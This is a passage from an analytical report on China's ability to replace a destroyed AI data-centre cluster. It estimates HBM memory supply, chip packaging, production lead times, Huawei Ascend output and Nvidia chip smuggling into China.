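Huawei's share falls because Cambricon, Alibaba, Baidu and others want the same memory. Epoch also counts memory from XMC, a smaller chipmaker in Wuhan. It sets XMC's output at a tenth of CXMT's and assigns all of that output to Huawei.

The supply in 2026 is much smaller than a full year at 30,000 wafers a month would provide. CXMT reaches that rate only at the end of the year, and Epoch allows five months from starting a memory wafer to finishing an accelerator. Accelerators finished in December therefore contain memory from wafers started in July, when CXMT was still starting fewer than 20,000 a month if the rate rose steadily. The gradual increase and the five-month delay together cut the 2026 estimate to a quarter of what it would otherwise be, which leaves the 240,000 950DTs. Patel and colleagues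 had reached a similar number a year earlier using a different method. They expected CXMT to make about 2 million stacks in 2026, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs.

Reports from autumn 2026 make even that look optimistic. Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026*, written after CXMT's results of 30 October, finds that no Chinese manufacturer can yet produce HBM in volume. CXMT's share prospectus lists no HBM project. The Information's *China's CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips* reports that CXMT has made small quantities of HBM3E, the generation that Nvidia's Blackwell chips use, and Reuters' sources expected limited production to begin by the end of December. Tom's Hardware also reports that since early 2024 XMC has been building a line with a capacity of 3,000 wafers a month, but found no confirmation that the line has produced anything.

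CXMT's Shanghai plant for stacking and packaging HBM isn't due until the end of 2026. Tom's Hardware gives its capacity as about 30,000 "units" a month without defining the term. That matches SemiAnalysis's forecast if the units are wafers, but if they are finished stacks, the plant could supply only 7,500 950DTs a month. Huawei says it designs its own HBM but doesn't name the manufacturer, so some HBM may also come from an unidentified source. On balance, 240,000 is better treated as a high estimate for 2026 than as a central one.

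CXMT is behind in quality too, though this matters less. One of Reuters' sources said CXMT's HBM3E performed more like SK Hynix's older HBM3 in tests, while Samsung was already selling HBM4. According to Epoch, the 950DT needs only HBM3-class memory. CXMT's slower product should therefore be good enough for it, but later Ascends will need faster memory.

CXMT has plenty of DRAM wafer capacity, with three factories that can each process around 100,000 wafers a month. After a loss of accelerators, the state could order it to move far more of that capacity to HBM. That would be expensive, because CXMT earned a gross margin of about 85% on its main business in the first half of 2026 and would be giving up ordinary memory to make HBM stacks, most of which fail. Equipment is the harder limit. In 2025, Patel and colleagues found that CXMT had not yet installed the tools to convert ordinary DRAM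 lines to HBM.

Export controls cover only some of the tools for stacking dies. In Epoch's list of this equipment, they apply to the machines that fill the vertical holes with metal and to American etching machines, but not to a Japanese competitor's etchers or to most equipment for dicing, bonding and inspection. Patel and colleagues add that CXMT stockpiled years' worth of tools in 2024, that it can use older bonding machines at lower speed, and that the Chinese packaging firms JCET and Tongfu are building their own stacking capacity. The controls will therefore probably slow the conversion but not stop it. Even so, a tool delivered after an attack would have to be installed and tuned before it produced anything, and the first wafers would then need another five months to become accelerators.

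Washington had not closed these gaps by late November 2026. The new licence requirement for overseas data centres leaves out HBM (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026), although sales of HBM to China still need a licence under the 2024 rule. Senator Tom Cotton has called for CXMT to be shut out of the American market (Seyfferth, *Senator Cotton fordert US-Verbot für Chinas Speicherhersteller CXMT*, 2026), and CXMT is suing the Pentagon over its designation as a Chinese military company (Wang, *CXMT's global DRAM push runs into US curbs*, 2026). Both disputes mainly concern CXMT's business abroad. Cutting off its tools and spare parts would slow its HBM production much more, especially if Japan joined in.

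### Smuggled memory

There is no public count of the HBM smuggled into China, so Epoch AI estimates it from company revenue. Two distributors of Samsung products, CoAsia and Faraday, allegedly sold restricted HBM to Chinese buyers, and both publish their revenue every month. Epoch treats revenue above their normal level as HBM sales, converts it into memory at $15 per gigabyte and assumes 80% goes to Huawei. On these assumptions, Huawei gets enough memory for 150,000 910Cs in 2025 and 80,000 950DTs in 2026.

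Epoch calls the estimate highly speculative and advises treating it as a scenario. Revenue can rise for legitimate reasons, and smuggling through other companies wouldn't appear in these accounts. By September 2025, the two distributors' revenues had returned to normal, so Patel and colleagues believed this trade had stopped after they exposed it. They thought other channels might remain.

The estimate of 80,000 chips depends as much on the assumed price of memory as on the distributors' revenue. *HBM smuggling* (Stan, 2026) cites an investigation by The Information in which a Shenzhen broker put one unit of HBM3E at about $4,000, up from several hundred dollars a year earlier. For a stack of 24 to 36 GB, that is $110 to $170 per gigabyte, at least seven times what Epoch assumes. If the distributors had charged such prices, the same revenue would represent memory for roughly 10,000 chips.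 This is an extreme case, because they probably charged much less than a street broker and prices were lower earlier in the year, but it shows that the 80,000 figure is too uncertain to rely on heavily.

South Korean customs had found about $560 million worth of trade violations by May 2026, and roughly a third involved strategic goods, according to *The Information раскрыло схему контрабанды запрещённых HBM-микросхем в Китай* (2026). These figures don't show how much HBM is smuggled, because strategic goods include much besides HBM and customs officers count only the violations they detect.

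Smuggled memory would be an unreliable way to replace a cluster. Refilling Ulanqab with 950DTs would take nearly a million stacks, which would cost about $4 billion at the broker's price. The Chinese state could afford that, but the steep price rise suggests that smugglers already can't meet demand. Stan adds that many stacks crack or warp on the way. Brokers also sell memory salvaged from old Nvidia accelerators, but this adds to Huawei's supply only by taking Nvidia chips out of use.

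According to Stan, Huawei has nevertheless told some customers that its next flagship, the Ascend 960DT, will largely use memory from Samsung and SK Hynix, and has asked some of them to find the memory themselves. The underlying report relies on anonymous sources. If the report is right, an operator who had just lost a cluster might need to buy HBM on the black market before Huawei could deliver any chips.

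### Doing without HBM

Huawei seems to have already designed one accelerator, the Ascend 950PR, to avoid the shortage. It has the same logic dies as the 950DT but probably uses something close to LPDDR, the low-power DRAM found in phones, which CXMT makes in large volumes. Epoch AI infers this from the chip's low bandwidth and from a purported photograph in which the memory sits too far from the logic dies to be HBM. But Tom's Hardware describes a Huawei card built on the 950PR as having 112 GB of HBM. If that is correct, the 950PR, which makes up half of Huawei's planned chips for 2026, depends on the scarce memory after all. Epoch's reading is more likely, given the low bandwidth and the large number of chips planned.

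| Memory source in 2026 | Chips it can equip | H100e |
|---|---|---|
| Stockpile, plus HBM smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 910Cs | 331,000 |
| CXMT and XMC | 240,000 950DTs | 121,000 |
| HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 950DTs | 40,000 |
| Non-HBM memory | 750,000 950PRs | 379,000 |

The chip numbers are Epoch's medians, converted here at 0.77 H100e for a 910C and about 0.5 for either 950.

Huawei intends the 950PR for prefill, where low memory bandwidth matters least. Before the chip went into production, Patel and colleagues dismissed LPDDR and similar memory as unsuitable for large-scale inference and for leading models trained with reinforcement learning. Others could reply that HBM matters less than this suggests, because the most compute-heavy part of training reuses each number so often that its speed depends on the logic die rather than the memory. If so, the HBM shortage would do little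 to stop China from rebuilding a training cluster.

One way to test this is to compare how much arithmetic each chip can do for every byte it reads from memory. A chip with a higher ratio has to reuse data more often to stay busy.

| Chip | Memory | Bandwidth | 8-bit operations per byte read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 80 GB | 3.35 TB/s | 590 |
| Ascend 950PR | 128 GB | 1.6 TB/s | 625 |
| Ascend 950DT | 96 GB | 4 TB/s | 250 |

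The 950PR has almost as much memory bandwidth relative to its computing speed as the H100, which American companies have used to train many large models. It computes about half as fast, so it needs only about half the bandwidth. For training on existing text, 950PRs would therefore be a reasonable replacement in terms of memory. Their weaker software and the network needed to connect twice as many chips would probably cause more trouble than memory.

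Reinforcement learning and chatbots are harder cases. A group of 950PRs has about as much total memory bandwidth as a group of H100s with the same arithmetic throughput, so it could in principle generate a similar amount of text. But each 950PR reads its memory at less than half the H100's speed, so the operator has to accept slower answers or split the model over more chips, which then spend more time exchanging data. In reinforcement learning, the longest answers can hold up a whole round of training. Patel and colleagues' verdict is too sweeping for a chip with the 950PR's bandwidth, but they are right about which work would suffer.

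The 910C, the chip probably installed at Ulanqab, has twice the memory bandwidth of the 950PR. Replacing the site's 910Cs with enough 950PRs to restore its arithmetic throughput would still leave it with about a quarter less memory bandwidth than before, a much smaller loss than the label "non-HBM" suggests.

Huawei could also put less HBM on each chip. A 950DT with two stacks instead of four would have 48 GB and 2 TB/s, which is still slightly more bandwidth relative to its computing speed than an H100 has, and the same memory supply would equip twice as many chips. However, operators would have to split models across more chips, and Huawei would need more logic dies from SMIC and time to redesign and test the package. Epoch cites reports that Nvidia may similarly cut the memory of its planned Rubin Ultra from 1 TB to as little as 192 GB because HBM is scarce for everyone.

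### The gap with Nvidia

Nvidia buys HBM from SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, which together sell nearly all the world's supply. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM as Huawei in 2026, after losses in stacking and packaging, if only Huawei's domestically made HBM is counted. Nvidia's chips also have 2.7 times as much computing power per gigabyte of HBM. On these figures, Nvidia has nearly 200 times as much computing power as Huawei.

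By 2028 the gap in usable HBM shrinks to 11 times as CXMT and XMC expand and their yields improve. Nvidia's advantage in computing power per gigabyte grows to 9 times, so the total gap in computing power is still about 100 times. The gap in memory bandwidth, which matters more for generating text, falls from 71 times to 32 times.

The 2026 figures overstate Huawei's present disadvantage because they leave out the stockpile, smuggled HBM and the 950PR. They are a better guide to what happens once foreign memory is gone. Huawei would fall furthest behind in HBM around the end of 2026, then recover as long as CXMT kept to its plans. Part of Nvidia's growing advantage per gigabyte comes from faster chips, which don't delay a Chinese operator that only wants to restore what it had. The growth in China's own HBM supply therefore matters more than the total gap with Nvidia when replacing a site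 of fixed size.

### A loss after the stockpile is gone

Suppose China lost Ulanqab in January 2027, with the foreign stockpile empty. Accelerators finished that month would contain memory from wafers started in August 2026. If CXMT's wafer starts rose steadily towards 30,000 and its yields stayed the same, domestic HBM would be enough for about 50,000 950DTs that month and more each month after. Huawei could then get enough memory for 246,000 chips in four to five months, provided no other customer received any.

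If CXMT were half a year behind that schedule, which the autumn's reports make plausible, replacement would take about seven months. For a loss at the end of 2027, the same calculation gives about two and a half months if CXMT is on schedule. All these waits would be considerably longer if only half of Huawei's HBM went to the struck project.

An emergency order for more HBM would hardly shorten the first of these waits, because additional wafers started on the day of the loss would take about five months to become accelerators. On the optimistic path, the site would already have its memory by then. In the meantime, the state could only redirect HBM already in production, taking it from other Chinese data centres.

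Ordinary memory would be much easier to find than HBM. Equipping 246,000 950PRs takes about 31 million GB, and if a DRAM wafer provides roughly 2,000 GB, CXMT could start enough wafers in about two days. An operator that mainly trained on existing text could therefore accept 950PRs instead of waiting for HBM. One that served chatbots or relied heavily on reinforcement learning would have a stronger reason to wait for 950DTs, or to take 950PRs first and add HBM chips later.

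## Finished Ascend accelerators: packaging, lead time and yearly output

Huawei probably finishes between 100,000 and 125,000 Ascend accelerators a month in 2026, equivalent to roughly 60,000 to 73,000 H100e. If all of them went to the Ulanqab campus, they would replace its 123,000 H100e in about two months. An order for extra chips would take around eight months to fill, because turning a wafer into a packaged Ascend takes roughly that long. A rebuilt cluster would therefore run mostly on chips that Huawei had already started making for other customers.

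### Joining the dies and the memory

Packaging begins with a factory making the interposer. It forms copper-filled holes in a silicon wafer, like those in HBM, and adds several layers of fine wiring on top. The interposer usually contains no transistors, so an older production line can make it. The packaging firm sets the logic dies and memory stacks on the interposer, melts thousands of tiny solder bumps to connect them and fills the gaps with resin. It then mounts the assembly on a larger substrate, which carries power and signals between the assembly and the rest of the server, and tests the result.

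The materials in the package expand by different amounts when heated, so the assembly can warp and pull joints apart. A die can also crack, and a bump can miss its contact or touch the bump next to it. Taking a finished package apart to recover the good pieces is seldom practical, so the manufacturer usually loses every logic die and memory stack in the package if one joint is bad.

At the 80% packaging yield that Epoch AI assumes, Huawei would have to assemble about 307,500 Ascend 950DTs to get the 246,000 that Ulanqab needs. The 61,500 failures would contain 123,000 logic dies and 246,000 HBM stacks. SMIC could replace the dies with about 2,500 wafers at Epoch's yields, but the HBM stacks would be much harder to replace. If Huawei raised its packaging yield from 80% to 90%, it would get an eighth more 950DTs from the same number of HBM stacks.

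Packages with more parts fail more often, for the same reason that taller memory stacks do. An Ascend 910C has ten main parts, two logic dies and eight HBM stacks. If 80% of 910Cs work after packaging, and every part is equally likely to cause a failure, each part is attached successfully about 97.8% of the time. A 950DT has six such parts and would yield 87% at the same success rate per part. A package with twelve would yield 77%, and one with twenty would yield 64%. In practice the parts are not equally likely to fail, since a large logic die is harder to attach than a small one, but the calculation shows why Huawei's plans for bigger packages are risky.

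Because SMIC's transistors are improving slowly, Huawei must either put more silicon in each package or accept weaker chips. *Can China even build data center AI chips?* (TechInsights, 2026) concluded in March that SMIC's N+3 process would not be viable for data-centre chips, because dies that large would have low yields. In May, *The $100 Billion Question* (TechInsights, 2026) considered a workaround in which smaller dies joined by advanced packaging give reasonable yields and large volumes. The Ascend 950 uses this approach.

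### Who does the packaging

SJ Semiconductor had about 85% of the Chinese market for packaging on an interposer in 2024 and about 8% of the world market, according to TrendForce's *China OSAT SJ Semiconductor Reportedly Raises RMB 5B in IPO* (2026). SMIC and the packaging firm JCET founded the company in 2014 in the eastern city of Jiangyin. Its largest client, listed in its prospectus only as "customer A", accounted for 41% of its revenue in 2022 and 74% in the first half of 2025. That client is probably Huawei, because Wang's *SJ Semiconductor advances 3D packaging as key Huawei partner* describes the two companies as close partners and because no other Chinese designer ships nearly as many accelerators.

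SJ Semiconductor's revenue quadrupled between 2022 and 2025, to 6.5 billion yuan. It has completed a third plant in Jiangyin and raised another 5 billion yuan on the Shanghai stock exchange in April 2026. Its competitor Tongfu, which packages chips for the American designer AMD, announced plans in January to raise 4.4 billion yuan, part of it for packaging computing chips, according to TrendForce. Between May and July, Chinese companies announced nearly ten large projects totaling almost 40 billion yuan in investment, according to TrendForce's *Chinese Advanced Packaging Firms Kicks-Start a New Round of Capacity Expansion* (2026).

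Much of that money will not help replace a cluster lost in the next two years. JCET's new 7.8 billion yuan plant in Shanghai, meant for AI servers, should start production only in the second half of 2028. The chip packager Forehope plans to spread its 10.3 billion yuan over eight years. Several other projects are for car chips or memory controllers.

Shipments give a rough idea of how many packages the existing plants can assemble. Huawei shipped 572,000 accelerators in the first half of 2026, according to figures from the market researcher IDC in The Standard's *Nvidia's China AI-chip share falls as Huawei closes gap, report finds*. That is about 95,000 a month, so at an 80% yield its suppliers must have assembled nearly 120,000 packages a month, unless some of the chips came from stock. At that pace, they could assemble enough packages for Ulanqab in under three months if they packaged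 nothing else. But many of the year's chips are 950PRs, which are probably easier to package if, as Epoch believes, they have no HBM and so need less dense wiring.

Export controls restrict packaging much less than lithography, because packaging uses much of the same equipment as HBM stacking, most of which is uncontrolled. Asia Times therefore considers Chinese packaging relatively immune to American technology restrictions. Chinese firms can still buy leading packaging tools. Besi, a Dutch maker of machines that bond dies directly without solder, made about 27% of its sales in China in the first half of 2025 and 45% by the fourth quarter, according to Epoch. The Chinese toolmaker Naura unveiled a competing machine in March 2026. Huawei won't need this kind of bonding for Ascends until about 2030, when it plans to stack logic dies on top of each other.

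Packaging held Huawei back in 2025. That September, people familiar with Huawei's plans told Bloomberg that difficulty joining two dies in the 910C partly explained a persistent shortage, but that output had improved meaningfully over the summer (*Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China*, carried by Gulf News). Patel and colleagues considered memory the tighter limit that same month. Epoch also assumes that memory sets the limit through 2028, but notes that its figures would become upper bounds if packaging or logic ran short first.

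The evidence for 2026 suggests that memory is a bigger obstacle than packaging. Huawei shipped almost twice as many accelerators in the first half of the year as in the first half of 2025, which its packagers couldn't have managed if packaging had been the main obstacle. For now, packaging mostly wastes scarce memory and puts no firm cap on output. It could become a cap from about 2028, when Huawei plans to put far more silicon in each Ascend. TSMC plans to make packages with room for 14 full-sized dies by then, up from 5.5 in 2026, so Huawei's suppliers would have to improve quickly to avoid falling further behind.

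### Eight months from wafer to accelerator

J.P. Morgan analysts estimated in 2025 that SMIC needed about six months to turn a blank wafer into finished 910C dies. Packaging and assembly into a module took another two months, according to 3DTested's *China's chip champions ramp up production of AI accelerators at domestic fabs*. SMIC's six months is nearly twice the 90 to 100 days TSMC takes for the same stage. Tom's Hardware compares SMIC's eight-month total with about three months at TSMC, but the TSMC figure excludes packaging and assembly.

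Repeated patterning explains part of the difference, since each pass adds hours of processing and another wait for a machine. SMIC could shorten the waits by moving wafers for a struck project to the front of every queue, which would probably save some weeks but delay other customers' orders. The newer N+3 process might be slower than the one J.P. Morgan looked at because it needs more patterning steps, or faster if SMIC's engineers have become more practised.

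Epoch counts its five-month lag from the memory wafer, whereas J.P. Morgan counts its eight months from the logic wafer. Both figures can be right if memory takes about three months, logic takes six and packaging adds two to either. The wait for extra accelerators then depends on what Huawei already has in stock.

| Parts in stock when the order arrives | Wait for the first extra accelerators |
|---|---|
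| Logic dies and memory | About 2 months |
| Logic dies only | About 5 months |
| Neither | About 8 months |

The middle row may be the most realistic for 950DTs. Memory is scarcer than logic, so Huawei has reason to keep a reserve of finished dies, though nobody outside the company knows how many 950 dies it holds. The last row applies to the largest reserve, the wafer capacity SMIC now uses for phone processors. If Beijing reassigned this capacity after an attack, SMIC would have to start with blank wafers, because a half-finished phone chip can't become an Ascend, and the first accelerators would come out about eight months later.

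A long lead time also means that many chips are in production at once. If Huawei finishes 125,000 accelerators a month and each takes eight months, about a million are at some stage between blank wafer and finished module. The real number is lower for the 910C, because some of its dies and memory came from old stockpiles. These chips already have buyers, but the state can easily change who receives them until delivery.

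Suppose China lost Ulanqab on 1 January and Huawei doubled its wafer orders the next day. The additional chips would appear in September. By then, Huawei would have finished nearly 590,000 H100e from wafers already in production, if it kept up Epoch's estimated 2026 pace. Even if it had run out of 910C parts and made only as many 950s as in 2026, it would have finished about 365,000 H100e, three times the amount lost at Ulanqab.

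The state could therefore rebuild the site well before an emergency order delivered any chips. The order would replace the chips the state had taken from other companies, so the lead time would mainly affect how long those companies waited. If the loss were several times larger than Ulanqab, or if several losses occurred at once, diversion alone would not be enough, and the eight-month lead time would delay the struck projects too.

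### How many Ascends Huawei makes

Estimates of Huawei's 2025 output vary by a factor of four, partly because they measure different things. The US Commerce Department said in June 2025 that China would make 200,000 AI chips that year. Bloomberg's sources described Huawei's own plans. Patel and colleagues, like Epoch, worked from supplies of dies and memory. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations in December 2025, McGuire took the upper end of the published figures as his median case. He found that Huawei couldn't catch up with Nvidia even if it made twice that many.

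| Estimate | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| US Commerce Department | 200,000 | not given |
| Bloomberg's sources | about 300,000 910Cs | 600,000 910Cs and 100,000 of a larger chip |
| McGuire, median case | 400,000 | 1 million |
| McGuire, high case | 800,000 | 2 million |
| Patel and colleagues | 805,000 | under 1 million without more foreign HBM |
| Epoch AI | 800,000 | 1.5 million |

Bloomberg also reported that Huawei would produce up to 1.6 million dies in 2026. These would make only 700,000 accelerators, because the 600,000 910Cs use two dies each and the 100,000 larger chips use four. The larger chip seems to be the one Huawei now sells as the 950DT. Epoch counts two logic dies in it, so Bloomberg's sources may have also counted its smaller input/output dies.

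According to IDC, Huawei shipped more than 300,000 accelerators in the first half of 2025, so the Commerce Department's figure for the whole year was much too low. IDC puts shipments in the first half of 2026 at 572,000. If Huawei ships the same number in the second half, its total for 2026 will be 1.14 million, more than in McGuire's median case. To reach Epoch's 1.5 million, it would have to ship about 930,000 in the second half, over 60% more than in the first. That is possible, because full-scale shipments of the 950PR were due to begin only in the second half.

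Epoch's total of 1.5 million chips is the sum of what each memory source can equip: 750,000 950PRs, 430,000 910Cs and 320,000 950DTs. Together they equal roughly 870,000 H100e, which matches Epoch's published figure of 880,000 within rounding. The Wall Street Journal has reported that Huawei also expects to ship 1.5 million Ascends in 2026. This agreement only modestly supports Epoch's estimate, since Huawei's expectation could be wrong in the same direction.

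The 950DTs are the least certain part of the total. Huawei scheduled the chip for the fourth quarter, so reaching the total would require it to deliver more than 100,000 a month from the start, with memory that CXMT was still struggling to make in autumn. Without them, the total falls to 1.18 million accelerators, or 710,000 H100e. This is very close to double IDC's first-half figure. The likely range for 2026 is therefore 710,000 to 880,000 H100e, or 60,000 to 73,000 a month, and the lower end looks somewhat more plausible.

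The monthly average also doesn't show that an operator would receive different chips over time. Parts for the 910C are running out, so replacements in 2027 will mostly be 950PRs and, as far as memory supply allows, 950DTs.

### Cambricon and the other designers

Epoch assumes that Huawei accounts for about 80% of the AI computing power China makes. If so, total domestic production in 2026 is between 890,000 and 1.1 million H100e, or about 75,000 to 90,000 a month.

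Huawei's lead is smaller by number of chips. IDC gives it 28% of the 2.0 million accelerators, foreign and domestic, shipped in China in the first half of 2026. Alibaba's subsidiary T-Head had 7%, Cambricon 5%, Baidu's subsidiary Kunlunxin 4% and Hygon 3%. These four shipped about 380,000 chips, two-thirds as many as Huawei. If Epoch's 80% figure is right, their chips are on average much weaker than Ascends.

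Cambricon has the most ambitious plans. According to Tom's Hardware, it aims to make around 500,000 accelerators in 2026, more than triple its 2025 output, including up to 300,000 of its best processors, the Siyuan 590 and 690. IDC's 5% corresponds to only about 100,000 chips in half a year, so Cambricon would have to quadruple its pace to reach that target. J.P. Morgan's older forecast of 300,000 to 350,000 large Cambricon chips from SMIC in 2026, reported by 3DTested, now looks high too.

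These companies could only partly help to replace a lost cluster. Each uses its own software, and a single large training run works best on identical chips, so officials couldn't simply combine whatever chips were available. The parent companies of T-Head and Kunlunxin also want most of their chips for themselves. It would be more practical for the smaller designers to supply inference services while Huawei's output went to the struck site.

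### Stronger chips from 2027

In September 2026, Huawei moved the expected arrival of its next-generation Ascend 960DT forward by three quarters, to the first quarter of 2027, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei details AI accelerator roadmap, pulls in next-generation Ascend NPUs*. The table shows the announced 8-bit speeds converted into H100e.

| Chip | Planned release | H100e | Memory | Memory bandwidth |
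|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950DT | Late 2026 | 0.5 | 96 or 144 GB | 4 TB/s |
| Ascend 960DT | Early 2027 | 1.0 | 288 GB | 9.6 TB/s |
| Ascend 960PR | Mid-2027 | 1.0 | 192 GB | 2.4 TB/s |
| Ascend 970 | 2028 | 1.8 | 288 GB | 14.4 TB/s |
| Ascend 980 | 2029 | 3.6 | 384 GB | 38.4 TB/s |

One 960DT would replace two 950DTs, so refilling Ulanqab would take about 122,000 packages instead of 246,000. But those packages would need 35 million GB of memory, 50% more than with the smaller version of the 950DT. As long as HBM is the limit, releasing the 960DT earlier would give Huawei a better chip but would not let it replace more computing power. The 970 would help more, because it nearly doubles the computing power with the same amount of memory.

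A release date is also a poor guide to volume. With a lead time of eight months, any 960DTs that Huawei delivers in March 2027 come from logic wafers that SMIC started around July 2026, so Huawei has already set the maximum number. Huawei's chairman, Eric Xu, said the company isn't expanding abroad for now because it can't meet domestic demand, according to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei*.

### Training on Ascends instead of Nvidia chips

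An operator that replaced lost Nvidia chips with Ascends would probably get less training done than the Ascends' H100e rating suggests. The 910C is rated at 0.77 H100e, but according to McGuire, DeepSeek, a leading Chinese AI developer, found that it performs 60% as well as an H100. Replacing 100,000 H100s would take about 130,000 910Cs based on the rating, but 167,000 based on DeepSeek's result. McGuire cites the result in a passage about training but doesn't say what kind of work DeepSeek measured, so the ratio for a large training run could be higher or lower.

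Software is the most obvious reason for the shortfall. Developers have spent many years tuning their programs for CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform. Huawei's equivalent, CANN, dates from 2018 and is less mature. Epoch reports that DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascends with help from Huawei engineers, but couldn't complete a training run and went back to Nvidia. Patel and colleagues also say that Huawei's chips delayed DeepSeek's next model. According to Bloomberg, big customers such as Alibaba and Tencent were still using their best Ascends mostly for inference in September 2025.

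The R2 episode is strong evidence that moving a frontier training run to Ascends was hard in 2025, even for a very capable team with Huawei's help. It is weaker evidence about 2027, because DeepSeek was using an older generation of chips and both companies have had time to fix what went wrong. The 950 supports CUDA's way of organising parallel work, which should make Nvidia-style programs easier to adapt, and it handles the 8-bit number format that the 910C lacks.

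Ascends have had their clearest success of 2026 in inference. DeepSeek optimised its V4 model, released in April, for the chips. Alibaba and Tencent were offering the model within hours, according to Tom's Hardware, and DeepSeek has since published tools to help other developers use Ascends. For training, Huawei reports "good results" from tests of the 950DT, but even Huawei, as the supplier, does not expect numerous Chinese developers to start training on it until 2027.

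Large training runs also depend on fast links between chips. Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 connects 384 910Cs so that all of them can exchange data at full speed at the same time. Each 910C has less than half the link bandwidth of an Nvidia Blackwell chip, but Nvidia's comparable system connects only 72 chips. A model that needs fast links among many chips may therefore suit Huawei's system better than a chip-by-chip comparison implies. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* adds that mainstream training software supports Huawei's links less well than Nvidia's.

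Huawei had installed more than 300 of these systems by September 2025, according to China's state broadcaster, CGTN (2025), and more than 1,000 a year later, according to City News Service's *Huawei Accelerates Ascend AI Chip Roadmap as Super-Node Deployments Scale Up*. If each has its full 384 chips, they hold about 384,000 910Cs. Ulanqab would need about 420 systems, well over half the number Huawei installed in those twelve months.

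The successor system for the 950 series can in theory link 8,192 chips, but they can't all communicate with each other at full speed. Chips in the same rack exchange data quickly, while data for a distant chip has to pass through several shared connections. Training would run well only if the software kept most of the traffic local. Huawei says the system is already in large-scale commercial use, but the version it showed in July 2026 had 1,024 chips, and Tom's Hardware has questioned which configuration customers have received.

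Reliability gets worse as the number of chips grows. In most large training runs, all the chips advance in step, so one failure can stop the whole run until the operator restarts it from a saved copy. If each chip, with its cables and optical parts, failed once in five years (an illustrative rate), a run on 10,000 chips would stop about every four and a half hours. If the operator replaced them with 20,000 weaker chips of equal reliability, the run would stop about every two hours. Huawei also relies more on optical links, which fail more often than the short copper links inside an Nvidia rack.

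A building's electricity supply may be too small to fully replace a lost cluster there. A CloudMatrix 384 draws nearly four times as much power as Nvidia's comparable Blackwell system, according to Tom's Hardware. If the lost cluster used Blackwells and the site had no spare power, its owner could restore only a fraction of its computing power there until the electricity supply grew.

These penalties depend heavily on what the site contained. Ulanqab probably runs on 910Cs already, so its operator has software that works on Ascends and halls designed for their power demand. The operator might need some months to adapt that software to the 950's new architecture. A laboratory that had trained only on Nvidia chips could easily spend longer on the software than on finding the accelerators. According to ServerNews, DeepSeek had been working with Huawei's chips for more than a year by October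 2026.

Beijing could avoid much of that delay by swapping chips between companies. A laboratory that lost its Nvidia chips could take over Nvidia chips that now run chatbots elsewhere, and the chatbots could move to new Ascends, which run them reasonably well. The owners would object and the swap would be disruptive, but it would be much faster than rewriting the training software during a crisis. It would work only if China had enough Nvidia chips of the right kind in places the state could reach.

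## Nvidia chips in China: smuggled, stockpiled, licensed and rented

At the end of 2025, roughly 1.1 million H100e of foreign accelerators were in China, nearly all from Nvidia, if ChinaTalk's count of legal imports and Epoch AI's estimate of smuggling are both about right. Most were presumably already in use by Chinese firms. The largest idle stock reported since then is about 600,000 Nvidia H200s in Hong Kong, enough to replace the Ulanqab campus almost five times over. Beijing has kept most of those chips off the mainland because it wants firms to rely less on American technology, but it could let them in after an attack.

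New supply looks much weaker. Smugglers probably bring in around 30,000 H100e a month, Nvidia has stopped its licensed shipments, and Washington has begun to cut off access to the computing power that Chinese firms rent abroad.

### How many chips smugglers have brought in

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that 660,000 H100e were smuggled into China through 2025, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Smuggled chips are diverted from the legitimate supply chain outside China and then resold inside China, so Epoch estimates the number diverted and the number resold separately. The two estimates should roughly agree.

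Epoch lists the schemes that prosecutors and journalists say diverted chips in 2024 and 2025. These alleged schemes add up to about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100e. Almost 90% of that computing power comes from two cases, involving the American server maker Super Micro and the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed. Epoch lowers the total to allow for false or exaggerated allegations, assuming that about 80% of the reporting is accurate. It then raises the total to allow for undiscovered schemes, assuming that the known cases cover about 25% of all diversion.

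A rough reconstruction shows that the estimate depends mainly on the detection rate. If three-quarters of the Super Micro chips and half of the missing Megaspeed chips reached China, the listed cases fall to 191,000 H100e, and 80% of that is 153,000. Dividing by a detection rate of 25% gives about 610,000, not far from the median of 530,000 in Epoch's simulation. A detection rate of 10% would give 1.5 million, and a rate of 80% would give 190,000. Those two results span nearly all of Epoch's interval for diversion, 180,000 to 1.6 million.

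For its resale estimate, Epoch multiplies the number of vendors in China's grey market by the number of chips each one sells. It uses a range of 38 to 150 vendors for 2024 and assumes a typical vendor sells 204 to 12,000 chips a year. It then adds about a fifth for buyers who import chips without a broker. The resulting median is 700,000 H100e, with an even wider interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

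Epoch has little direct evidence for its 25% detection rate, which it based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. Its text gives a range of 10 to 80%, but one of its notes gives 10 to 60%. If the 25% applies to volume, three schemes of Super Micro's size remain hidden for every one that prosecutors find. That seems like a lot, since a scheme worth billions of dollars involves many people and leaves many records. If large schemes are easier to detect than small ones, the true total is probably below Epoch's median.

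The combined interval is also too narrow. Epoch averages random draws from the two estimates, which lets their errors partly cancel out. But the estimates share some evidence, and an error in that evidence would push both in the same direction. For example, the Financial Times repeatedly found Super Micro servers on the Chinese grey market in 2025, and some of those may be the servers in the American indictment.

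ChinaTalk's estimate of 452,000 H100e is lower than Epoch's partly because ChinaTalk assumes weaker chips, whereas Epoch thinks about half of the chips smuggled in 2025 were the more powerful Blackwells. ChinaTalk's estimate also implies fewer smuggled chips, 378,000 compared with Epoch's 466,000. The two estimates are not independent, because both build on earlier work by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank.

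### The routes

In March 2026, American prosecutors charged a co-founder of Super Micro with running a $2.5 billion scheme that sent the company's servers to China through a sham company in Southeast Asia. He has pleaded not guilty, according to Fortune (2026). BISI's *AI Chip Smuggling* (2026) says he and two colleagues allegedly faked documents and set up dummy equipment to pass audits. According to the indictment, $510 million worth of servers reached China in April and May 2025. That is about 29,000 H100e at Epoch's conversion rate for the whole case.

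Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between 2023 and November 2025, but Nvidia found only about 86,000 when it inventoried Megaspeed's sites. The other 50,000 or so may be in China, in storage or somewhere else. C4ADS (2026), an American non-profit that uses public records to trace illicit networks, traced Megaspeed's ownership to a network of ultimate owners who may have ties to China.

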